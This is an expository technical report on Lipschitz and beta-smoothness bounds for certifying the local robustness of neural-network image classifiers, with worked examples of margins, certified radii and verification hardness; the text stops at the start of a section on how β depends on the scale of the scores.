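# Beta-smoothness and Lipschitz assumptions in local robustness certificates for neural networks

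## Background: scores, margins, perturbation balls and certificates

A local robustness certificate proves that a classifier's prediction at a given input stays the same under any change to that input smaller than a stated size. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks that label images. The proofs that take less computation rely on an assumption about how a network's outputs vary with its input. A Lipschitz assumption limits how fast the outputs change, and a beta-smoothness assumption limits how fast their gradients change.

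The proofs address a weakness that became known in the early 2010s. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible, deliberately chosen perturbation of a test image could change a network's prediction, and named such inputs "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that networks often give wrong answers to these inputs with high confidence. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that harmful perturbations take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance unless they are large. Ordinary testing can therefore easily miss them. Their tutorial also describes how many proposed defences withstood the attacks of their day until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakened them. A proof that covers every small perturbation does not depend on which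 attacks are known.

### Scores and margins

A classifier computes a numerical score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The function that maps an input to a class's score is that class's score function. In a typical network, the scores are logits, the raw outputs of the last layer. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities but keeps their order, so it doesn't change the prediction. In this report, "score" means the logit unless otherwise stated.

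The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. If an image scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, the network predicts cat, with a margin of 2 over dog and 4 over truck. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive, and changes if any margin becomes negative.

Both kinds of assumption apply to the scores and margins, and there is a reason for that. The predicted label jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary, so no limit on its rate of change could hold there, whereas the scores underneath vary continuously. A toy margin with two inputs makes the later definitions concrete:

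m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

At the input x = (1, 3) this margin is 3 + 12 − 5 = 10. The decision boundary is the line where m(x) = 0.

### Norms, balls, gradients and Hessians

A norm assigns a length to a perturbation. Most certificates use the ℓp family. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). The vector (3, 4) has ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm 5. Its ℓ∞ norm, the largest entry in absolute value, is 4.

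The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. With ε = 2 in the Euclidean norm, the ball around (1, 3) is a disc of radius 2. A radius must be stated with its norm, because the same perturbation can have very different lengths in different norms. For example, a common test lets every colour value of an ImageNet picture move by 4/255 of its range. If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture move that far, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ length of about 0.016 and a Euclidean length of about 6.1. Some researchers use "ball" more broadly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines it as whatever set of points an adversary may choose from, which for text could include insertions of words. Lipschitz and smoothness certificates need a distance, so the balls here are norm balls, and Euclidean by default.

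A classifier is robust at x for radius ε if every margin stays positive throughout the ball. A large margin at x does not guarantee robustness, because the margin may fall steeply nearby.

The gradient measures that steepness. It is the vector of the margin's partial derivatives, one for each input coordinate, and a small step δ changes the margin by roughly the inner product of the gradient with δ. For the toy margin, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The dual norm of the gradient is its largest inner product with any step of length one, which is the worst-case rate of change. If steps are measured in the ℓp norm, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the Euclidean norm is its own dual and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The toy margin therefore falls by at most 5 per unit of Euclidean distance and at most 7 per unit of ℓ∞ distance.

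Because the slope of this margin is constant, dividing the margin's value by its slope gives the exact distance to the boundary, which is 10/5 = 2 in the Euclidean norm and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in ℓ∞. The nearest boundary point in the Euclidean norm is (−0.2, 1.4), and substituting it into m gives zero.

The Hessian and its spectral norm describe how the slope of a neural network's margin varies across inputs. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, which equals its largest singular value. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and stretches no vector by more than a factor of 5, so its spectral norm is 5. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. For example, the function x₁² − 3x₂² has gradient (2x₁, −6x₂), so its Hessian has 2 and −6 on the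 diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The spectral norm of that Hessian is 6, so the gradient changes by at most 6 times the distance moved.

### Certificates and attacks

The distance from an input to a network's decision boundary is usually unknown. A certificate gives a lower bound on this distance, called the certified radius, within which the prediction provably cannot change. An attack searches for a nearby input that the network classifies differently. If it finds one, the distance to that input is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A failed attack gives no bound, because the search may have missed such an input.

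In the toy example, the true distance to the boundary is 2. Someone who knew only that the slope is at most 8 could certify a radius of 10/8 = 1.25. An attacker who changed only the first coordinate would reach the boundary after moving 3.33. These are valid lower and upper bounds on the true distance, and they differ because the slope bound is loose and the attacker tried only one coordinate.

To check an attack, one runs the network on the perturbed input and reads off the label. Very close to the boundary, different software may round differently and disagree about that label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how an annual contest between verification tools now handles this. If the reference software confirms a counterexample only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it keeps its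 points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

The same two-sided picture holds for whole test sets. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly at that radius. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified inputs whose certified radius is at least ε. If a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5, then certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. Accuracy under attack errs the other way, because it credits the network with every input that the attack failed to break:

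certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Switching to a stronger attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by about four percentage points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four image classifiers with adversarial training (training on attacked images). On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, one of them, a ResNet-101, scored 71.0% without an attack, 46.5% against a 100-step gradient attack, and 42.2% against AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks. At least 43 pictures therefore withstood the gradient attack but not AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy could be lower still, and only a proof could rule that out.

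Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and the ability to prove it are separate properties. A network may resist every perturbation in a ball even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a one-line formula gives the distance to the boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

A certificate does not show that the prediction is right. If a network confidently mistakes a husky for a wolf, a certificate proves only that it makes the same mistake throughout the ball. Certified accuracy accounts for this by checking predictions against the labels of a test set, but a deployed classifier has no such labels. Stability in small balls also does not determine how a network classifies images in general. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen robust classifiers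 that were not used to generate the images matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

### Why exact verification is intractable

An alternative to making assumptions about slopes is to try to compute robustness exactly with a complete verifier. Given a network, an input and a radius, it either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. A binary search over the radius would then converge on the true distance from the input to the nearest counterexample.

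The obstacle is easiest to see in ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly search a box-shaped ball for a counterexample. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that avoids splitting many of the units into on and off cases. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

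Katz and colleagues also argued that no cleverness removes the difficulty in general, because the problem is NP-complete. Such a problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them (P = NP), which most computer scientists think impossible. Their argument encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can test a clause:

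y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 0 if all three conditions fail and 1 otherwise. The sum over all clauses counts how many hold, so the output can reach the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The original proof had two gaps. Its method for pushing real-valued inputs towards 0 or 1 allowed solutions that matched no true-or-false assignment, and it didn't show that a counterexample can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, but tractable if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks only four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1.

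Strictly, the NP-complete task is finding a counterexample. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states that the complementary task, proving that none exists, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known kind of robustness proof is always short.

Approximating the distance is also hard in the worst case. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the ℓ1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons (ln n is about 9 for 10,000 neurons). Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that exact verification still has hard cases when random noise is added to the weights, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

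These theorems concern the worst network an adversary could design, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks. Results in practice are more encouraging. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning tool settled 2,575 instances in the main track, 1,493 of them with proofs. But the vision transformers in that contest had only two or three layers, because the proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible, and they classified only about 60% of small CIFAR-10 images correctly. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

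### Three questions about any assumption

Faster proofs give up completeness, so they may fail to certify a prediction that is robust. The loss can be modest. On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact distance, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, with a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Lipschitz certificates divide the margin by an upper bound on its slope, and smoothness certificates combine the slope at x with an upper bound on how fast that slope can change. Each relies on a constant for its bound, and an inaccurate constant can make the certified radius invalid or too small.

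The attention layers at the core of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, as Brau and colleagues explain, so a certificate that relies on one has no basis. A finite constant may still exist on a limited region.

A certificate requires a sound bound on the Lipschitz constant, meaning a number proved to be at least as large as the true constant. The steepest slope among a million sampled points is not a sound bound, because the slope may be steeper between the samples. An estimate that is too low yields a radius that is too large, so the certificate may be false. Weng and colleagues make this distinction for CLEVER, a robustness score that scales to large ImageNet networks and tracks the true distance well on small ones but does not certify robustness.

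A valid slope bound can still be too large to certify a useful radius. With a margin of 10, a slope bound of 5 certifies a radius of 2, while a bound of 5,000 certifies a radius of 0.002. The simplest sound method for ordinary feed-forward networks multiplies the bounds for each layer. In Weng and colleagues' experiments on deep networks, the radii certified by this method were often close to zero.

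## Lipschitz constants and gradient norms

The Lipschitz constant of a margin is the largest ratio between a change in the margin and the distance the input moved:

L = max |m(y) − m(z)| / ‖y − z‖, over pairs of different points y and z

Strictly, L is the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds, because the ratios may approach a limit without reaching it. If the input moves a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d.

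The value of L depends on which pairs of points it covers. The global constant covers every pair in the input space, and a local constant covers only pairs inside a stated region, usually the perturbation ball. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, add an anchored constant, which fixes one point at the input x and varies the other. This is enough for a certificate at x, because the certificate compares x only with perturbed versions of x.

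The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, shows how far apart these numbers can be. Take the input 2 and the region from 1 to 3. The slope at 2 is about 0.07. The steepest straight line from the curve's point at 2 to another of its points in the region has slope 0.20, which is the anchored constant. Lines between two arbitrary points of the region can get as steep as 0.42, the local constant. Over the whole number line the steepest slope is 1, at zero. In general:

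gradient norm at x ≤ anchored constant ≤ local constant ≤ global constant

This order holds only if the anchored and local constants refer to the same region. Over the whole line, the anchored constant of tanh at 2 is about 0.58, as Entesari and colleagues show in a figure, which exceeds the local constant of 0.42 from 1 to 3.

### Why the constant equals the largest gradient norm

On a convex region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant L equals the largest gradient norm in the region.

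The margin's gradient norm cannot exceed L at any point. For smaller and smaller steps from y in the direction in which the margin changes fastest, the ratio of the margin's change to the step's length approaches the gradient norm at y. L is at least as large as every such ratio, so it is at least as large as their limit.

Nor can L exceed the largest gradient norm, G. The change in the margin between y and z is the accumulated slope along the line that joins them:

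m(z) − m(y) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(y + s(z − y)) · (z − y) ds ≤ G ‖z − y‖

The inequality follows from the definition of the dual norm and is known as Hölder's inequality.

The largest gradient norm over a region may not be a Lipschitz constant there if the line between two inputs leaves the region. For example, suppose the region is made up of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and a function is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. Its gradient is zero throughout the region, but it changes by 1 between the inputs 1 and 2, so its Lipschitz constant there is 1. Certificates avoid this problem because norm balls are convex. The set of valid images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, is also convex. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that if attackers must submit valid images, a certificate can use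 the largest gradient norm over the valid images in the ball. Because this set is no larger than the full ball, the resulting constant is either lower or unchanged.

ReLU networks have no gradient at their kinks, but they are linear between them. The Lipschitz constant over the region is still the largest gradient norm among the linear pieces that the region meets.

This equality replaces a search over pairs of points with a search over single points. The search is still hard for a network with thousands of inputs, so practical methods compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

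### The certificate: margin divided by L

Suppose a perturbation δ changes the prediction from class c to class j. The margin of c over j must then fall from its value at x, m_j(x), to zero or below. It falls by at most L_j‖δ‖, where L_j is that margin's Lipschitz constant, so ‖δ‖ must be at least m_j(x)/L_j. Any shorter perturbation leaves c ahead of j. The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all competing classes:

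radius = min over j ≠ c of m_j(x) / L_j

With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the radius is 2/4 = 0.5. With several classes, the radius is the smallest ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, which may come from a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the margin over dog is 2 with a constant of 4, and the margin over truck is 4 with a constant of 16. The ratios are 0.5 for dog and 0.25 for truck, so the prediction is guaranteed only up to a radius of 0.25, even though truck scores lower than dog.

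A global constant makes the formula valid as it stands. A local constant adds a condition, because a bound on the slope inside a ball of radius R gives no information about the slope outside it. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore cap the radius at R and choose the R that gives the best result:

radius = max over R of min( R, min over j of m_j(x) / L_j(R) )

Here L_j(R) is the local constant on the ball of radius R. A larger ball can only raise the constant and lower the ratio, so the best R is usually where the ratio equals the cap. Suppose the margin is 2 and the local constant is 2 + 4R. A ball of radius 0.25 has a constant of 3 and a ratio of 0.67, but the cap limits the certified radius to 0.25. A ball of radius 1 has a constant of 6, which gives a certified radius of 0.33. The ratio equals the cap at R = 0.5, where the constant is 4 and the certified radius is 0.5. In their experiments,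 Hein and Andriushchenko found the best R by binary search.

The certificate equals the true distance only if the margin falls at the full rate L all the way to the nearest boundary point. Linear classifiers, such as the earlier toy example, meet this condition. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are networks built to come close to meeting it. These networks have a gradient norm of 1 near the boundary, so the margin there is the distance to the boundary. For other networks, the margin falls at less than rate L for at least part of the way, so the certificate understates the distance.

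### How much a local constant helps

Hein and Andriushchenko expected local constants to give much larger radii than global ones. They argued that a good robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp changes determine its global constant, but an input in the middle of a flat region may have a small local constant. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For a network trained without regularization on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the radii from the global constant averaged 0.69 of those from the local constants. For a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the average was 0.13. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

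Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, separated the reasons why the certified radius was too short for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Their computed upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest gradient norm they could find. Replacing the global constant with a local one would have lengthened the radius by a factor of only 1.13. The smallest perturbations an attack found were 1.82 times as long as that local radius. These ratios are rough because the largest norm found may be below the true constant, but they suggest that the loose upper bound shortened the certified radius far more than the use of a global constant did.

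The results are compatible. Hein and Andriushchenko compared upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, not the constants themselves, so some of their eightfold gain may have come from a tighter bounding method. Tsuzuku and colleagues also found that training can shrink the gap. In a network they trained to have large margins relative to its Lipschitz constant, the computed bound was only 1.42 times the largest gradient norm found.

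### Where the factor √2 comes from

Many methods bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, which has one entry per class, and not that of a margin. Call this constant L_F. If the input moves a Euclidean distance r, the score vector moves by at most L_F × r in Euclidean length. The margin is the difference between two of its entries. The worst case for a given length is that one entry falls and the other rises by the same amount, L_F × r/√2 each. The margin then falls by √2 × L_F × r, which gives the certificate that Tsuzuku and colleagues proved:

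radius = m(x) / (√2 L_F)

With a margin of 2 and L_F = 4, this certifies a radius of about 0.35. At that distance the score vector can move by up to 1.41, which is enough for the top score to fall by 1 and the runner-up to rise by 1, producing a tie. If we knew only that each score had a Lipschitz constant of 4, both scores could change at the full rate at once. The margin's constant could then be as high as 8, and the certified radius would be 0.25.

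Bounding each margin directly avoids the factor and can give much larger radii, because changes that two scores share cancel in their difference. For example, adding the same steep function to every score leaves all margins and predictions unchanged but can make L_F arbitrarily large. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, start with a bound that assumes the top score falls and all the others rise by their maximum amounts, then tighten it by using a separate constant for each pair of classes. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, describe the bound from the whole network's constant as relatively crude.

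Pairwise constants take little extra computation if the last layer is linear. Let L_sub be the constant of the network up to that layer, and let w_c and w_j be the weight rows that produce the scores of classes c and j. The margin's constant is then at most L_sub × ‖w_c − w_j‖. Suppose L_sub = 1 and the two rows are (3, 1) and (3, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the margin's constant is at most 1. The spectral norm of the matrix with these two rows is about 4.3, so using L_F instead gives a bound of 4.3 × √2 ≈ 6.1 and a radius about six times smaller. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the pairwise version in their experiments.

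### Other perturbation norms

The margin certificate has the same form in any ℓp norm, provided that L is defined with the same norm for distances. L is then the largest dual norm of the gradient. For the toy margin, with value 10 and gradient (3, 4), the ℓ1 radius is 10/4 = 2.5, because the dual of the ℓ1 norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

For a Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual of ℓp. Luo and colleagues prove this for a constant defined with the ℓp norm on both inputs and scores. In ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because the norm bounds only the largest change, so one score can fall and another rise by the full amount. In ℓ1 the factor is 1, because the norm bounds the sum of all the changes, so the fall in one score and the rise in another cannot together exceed that bound.

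A Euclidean certificate also implies one in ℓ∞, though usually a weak one. If no coordinate of an n-dimensional input moves by more than r, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most r√n. Dividing a Euclidean radius by √n therefore gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For the ImageNet pictures described earlier, this means dividing by 388. In the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for large certificates, the median Euclidean radius was 1.02. Its images had 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so this gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.036. They acknowledge that Kolter and Wong, working directly in ℓ∞, had certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples with the same architecture, though with much more computation.

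### Why the gradient at one point certifies nothing

Computing the gradient norm g at x takes one backward pass through the network, whereas bounding L takes a proof about infinitely many points. It is tempting to divide the margin by g. The following margin has a single input and shows what can go wrong:

m(x) = −tanh(100(x − 0.1))

At x = 0 the margin is almost exactly 1 and the slope is only about 8 × 10⁻⁷, so m/g gives an estimated radius of about 1.2 million. But the margin drops steeply near x = 0.1 and crosses zero at that point, so the true radius is 0.1. The slope is steepest at the crossing, where its magnitude is 100.

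| Constant used | Value | Margin divided by constant | Valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at x = 0 | 0.0000008 | 1,200,000 | No |
| Anchored, within 0.1 of x | 10 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Local, within 0.083 of x | 12 | 0.083 | Yes |
| Anchored, whole line | 16.6 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Global | 100 | 0.01 | Yes |

The global constant certifies only a tenth of the true radius, because using it amounts to assuming that the margin falls at its steepest rate from the start. The anchored constant on the small interval happens to give the exact true radius, because no line from the point at x = 0 to another point of the curve in that interval is steeper than the line to the boundary. In a real network, nobody can get these constants directly from a formula, so the smaller ones help only if we can prove bounds on them.

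A steeper step makes the gradient more misleading. If 1,000 replaces 100 in the formula, the true radius is still 0.1, but the slope at x = 0 shrinks to about 10⁻⁸⁴ and m/g grows accordingly. A defence can produce the same pattern by flattening the scores around the training images without moving the boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite several earlier papers that found that gradient sizes give "a false sense of security" for this reason.

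The ratio m/g can also underestimate the robust radius. At x = 0, the margin 2 − tanh(x) has value 2 and gradient norm 1, so m/g is 2. But this margin never falls below 1, so no perturbation changes the prediction.

The gradient norm g does limit the radius that a Lipschitz certificate can give. L is at least g whichever region it covers, so m/L cannot exceed m/g, as Entesari and colleagues note in one of their proofs. In the last example, the certified radius can be at most 2, although the true radius is infinite. If m/g is smaller than the required radius, computing a better bound on L will not help.

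### Why L means little without the margins

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number a leaves the order of the classes unchanged, and so every prediction too. Each margin grows by the factor a and so does each Lipschitz constant, and the two cancel:

(a × m) / (a × L) = m / L

If the margin is 2 and L is 4, dividing the scores by 4 gives a margin of 0.5 and a constant of 1. The radius is 0.5 in both cases. Rescaling can make any network with a finite constant 1-Lipschitz without making it more robust.

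A network with a larger Lipschitz constant L may still have larger certificates, because the certified radius is the margin divided by L. A margin of 0.3 with L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.3, while a margin of 50 with L = 100 certifies 0.5. For a classifier with two scores, *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) tests a radius ε by checking whether ε times the constant is smaller than the gap between the scores.

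Many training methods rescale the logits by dividing them by a temperature τ before the softmax. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing by τ is the same as multiplying L by 1/τ, and treats the two as a single setting. Two papers that report different values of L may therefore differ only in where they apply the temperature. Certified radii, or certified accuracy at a stated radius, allow a fair comparison.

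A margin reported without L is just as uninformative. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. An ordinary 56-layer network (ResNet-56) has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/0.07 ≈ 146. The other network's layers limit the Lipschitz constant of its score vector to 1, and its margin certifies a radius of about 0.24.

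The same objection applies to *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which multiplies the gap between the top two output probabilities by √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 and presents the result as a certified radius. The formula contains no constant that depends on the network. For an input at distance 0.1 from the boundary, multiplying the logits by a large enough number pushes the top probability towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the score approaches 1.25. The boundary does not move, so the score cannot be a valid certificate for an arbitrary classifier. It may still be useful for ranking, since Li and colleagues report that it orders 17 CIFAR-10 models much as AutoAttack does. They also describe a calibrated version that adjusts the temperature using known adversarial examples.

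Within a single network the scale is fixed, so margins can at least help rank inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports correlations of up to 0.86 between the logit margin and the estimated distance to the boundary in some robustly trained models. A small Lipschitz constant implies that an input with a large margin is far from the boundary, but an input with a small margin may be far from it too, so the constant alone does not guarantee such a correlation. The paper proposes that the correlation arises from a stronger property, which is that the layers before the last one preserve distances near the boundary up to a constant factor.

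## What beta-smoothness means and how it differs from a Lipschitz bound

A score function f is β-smooth on a region if it has a gradient at every point there and the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved:

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ β ‖y − z‖, for all y and z in the region

β is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient. If β = 4, moving the input by 0.5 changes the gradient by at most 2. Distances in this section are Euclidean; for another norm, the change in the gradient is measured in the dual norm. Entesari and colleagues call the smallest valid β the curvature constant. Like L, β has global, local and anchored versions.

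The gradient at x gives a linear forecast of the score nearby, and β limits the error of that forecast:

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · δ| ≤ (β/2) ‖δ‖²

The factor of one half comes from adding up the error of the linear approximation along the straight line from x to x + δ. After a fraction s of the step, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most βs‖δ‖, so the error grows at a rate of at most βs‖δ‖². Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives a total error of at most (β/2)‖δ‖². With β = 4 and a step of length 0.5, the error is at most 0.5. Halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter of its value.

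If f has second derivatives, its smoothness constant β on a convex region equals the largest spectral norm of its Hessian there. The earlier example x₁² − 3x₂² therefore has β = 6. The proof is the same as the one that links L to the largest gradient norm, with the gradient in place of the score.

The gradient definition also covers some functions that lack a Hessian at certain points. One is the exponential linear unit (ELU), an activation function equal to z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 otherwise. Its slope is eᶻ for negative z and 1 from zero onward, so the slope never changes faster than at rate 1. ELU is therefore 1-smooth, even though its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero and doesn't exist there.

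### Upward and downward curvature

The constant β limits the size of the curvature, regardless of its sign. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses separate lower and upper bounds, a and b, on the Hessian's eigenvalues. The second derivative in any direction then lies between a and b, and β is the larger of |a| and |b|. For x₁² − 3x₂², a is −6 and b is 2, so β is 6.

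Only downward curvature can make a margin fall faster than its gradient at x indicates:

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − g‖δ‖ + (a/2) ‖δ‖²

Suppose the margin's curvature lies between a = −1 and b = 100. The two-sided constant is then 100, which guarantees only that the margin drops at most 50‖δ‖² below its linear approximation. The one-sided bound, which uses only a, tightens this to 0.5‖δ‖². If the margin never curves downwards, a can be zero and the linear approximation is a valid lower bound.

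Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, apply the one-sided idea to the Hessian at a single point. To bound a function from above, they use the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at x if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The Hessian may change away from x, so they also need its Lipschitz constant, which adds an error term proportional to ‖δ‖³.

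### From scores to margins

The margin between two β-smooth scores is at worst 2β-smooth. Its gradient is the difference between the two scores' gradients, and each of those changes by at most β times the distance moved, so the difference changes by at most 2β times that distance. The scores x² and −x² reach this limit, since each is 2-smooth and their difference, 2x², is 4-smooth.

Subtracting one score from another cancels the curvature they share. For example, the scores x² + 3x and x² are both 2-smooth, but their margin is 3x, which has no curvature. Singla and Feizi take advantage of this by bounding the curvature of the margin directly, as do Entesari and colleagues.

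The margin is the predicted class's score minus the competitor's. If the curvature of the predicted class's score lies between a₁ and b₁, and that of the competitor's score lies between a₂ and b₂, then the margin's curvature lies between a₁ − b₂ and b₁ − a₂. Upward curvature in the competitor's score therefore lowers the margin's curvature.

### Neither assumption implies the other

Some one-line functions satisfy one assumption and not the other:

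| Function | Global Lipschitz constant | Global smoothness constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 | 5 | 0 |
| x²/2 | none | 1 |
| \|x\| | 1 | none |
| sin(kx)/k | 1 | k |

The slope of x²/2 is x, which changes at a steady rate of 1 but grows without limit. The slope of |x| never exceeds 1 in size, but it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Between −0.001 and 0.001 it changes by 2 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 1,000. Closer pairs of points on either side of zero give ever larger ratios, so no finite β bounds the ratio for every pair.

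A function can have a small Lipschitz constant and a large β. For example, the slope of sin(kx)/k is cos(kx), which stays between −1 and 1, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 1 for every k > 0. Its second derivative is −k sin(kx), so its smallest valid β is k, which can be arbitrarily large. With k = 1,000, the function never rises above 0.001, yet its slope changes from 1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.003.

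An L-Lipschitz function has gradients of length at most L, so its gradients at two inputs differ by at most 2L, however far apart the inputs are. Beta-smoothness requires the difference to be at most β times the distance between the inputs, so the limit shrinks in proportion to that distance.

### Links between the two constants

On a bounded region, smoothness does imply a Lipschitz bound. At distance d from x, the gradient norm is at most g + βd, so on the ball of radius ε around x:

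L ≤ g + βε

In the earlier example, −tanh(100(x − 0.1)), the gradient at x = 0 was not enough to bound the local Lipschitz constant, but combining it with β-smoothness gives a bound. Here β is about 7,700, so the constant within 0.1 of x = 0 is at most about 770. This bound is valid but loose, since the true value is 100.

The anchored constant has a tighter bound. The score changes by at most g‖δ‖ + (β/2)‖δ‖², and dividing by the distance ‖δ‖ shows that the constant is at most g + βε/2. Converting β to a local Lipschitz constant first doubles the curvature term, because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole distance.

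If separate values of L and β are available, the better choice depends on the distance. Over a step of length ε, the Lipschitz assumption allows a change of Lε, and smoothness allows gε + βε²/2. Entesari and Fazlyab note that smoothness gives the tighter limit when

ε ≤ 2(L − g)/β

If L = 5, g = 1 and β = 4, the threshold is a step of length 2. For a step of length 1, the Lipschitz assumption limits the change in the function to 5, while smoothness limits it to 3. For a step of length 3, the limits are 15 and 21, so the Lipschitz bound is tighter. Smoothness helps most when the function is much flatter at x than at its steepest point and β is moderate.

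Another inequality applies to a function that is non-negative and β-smooth on the whole space, as many losses are:

g² ≤ 2βf

If g is the length of the gradient, a step of length g/β against the gradient lowers the linear forecast by g²/β. The forecast's error is at most g²/(2β), so f falls by at least g²/(2β). Since f can't drop below zero, it must have been at least g²/(2β) at the start, which proves that g² ≤ 2βf. The two sides are equal for x²/2. For this proof, f must be non-negative and β-smooth on the whole space, because the step may leave a smaller region. For example, f(x) = x is non-negative and 0-smooth on the interval from 0 to 1, but it violates the bound at zero, where its squared slope is 1 and its value is 0.

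The reverse inequality, in which the squared slope is at least some positive constant times the loss, does not hold in general. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as a counterexample. As z grows, its squared slope shrinks much faster than its value, so no such constant works for every z.

A margin becomes negative beyond the decision boundary, so it need not satisfy g² ≤ 2βm. Where it violates the inequality, the argument proves that a boundary exists nearby. Entesari and colleagues turn this into an "attack certificate", which guarantees that a counterexample lies just beyond a distance of

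(g − √(g² − 2βm)) / β

With m = 1, g = 4 and β = 4, this is about 0.29. A Lipschitz constant alone cannot give such a guarantee, because a margin that is the same everywhere satisfies every Lipschitz bound.

### Why β depends on the scale of the scores

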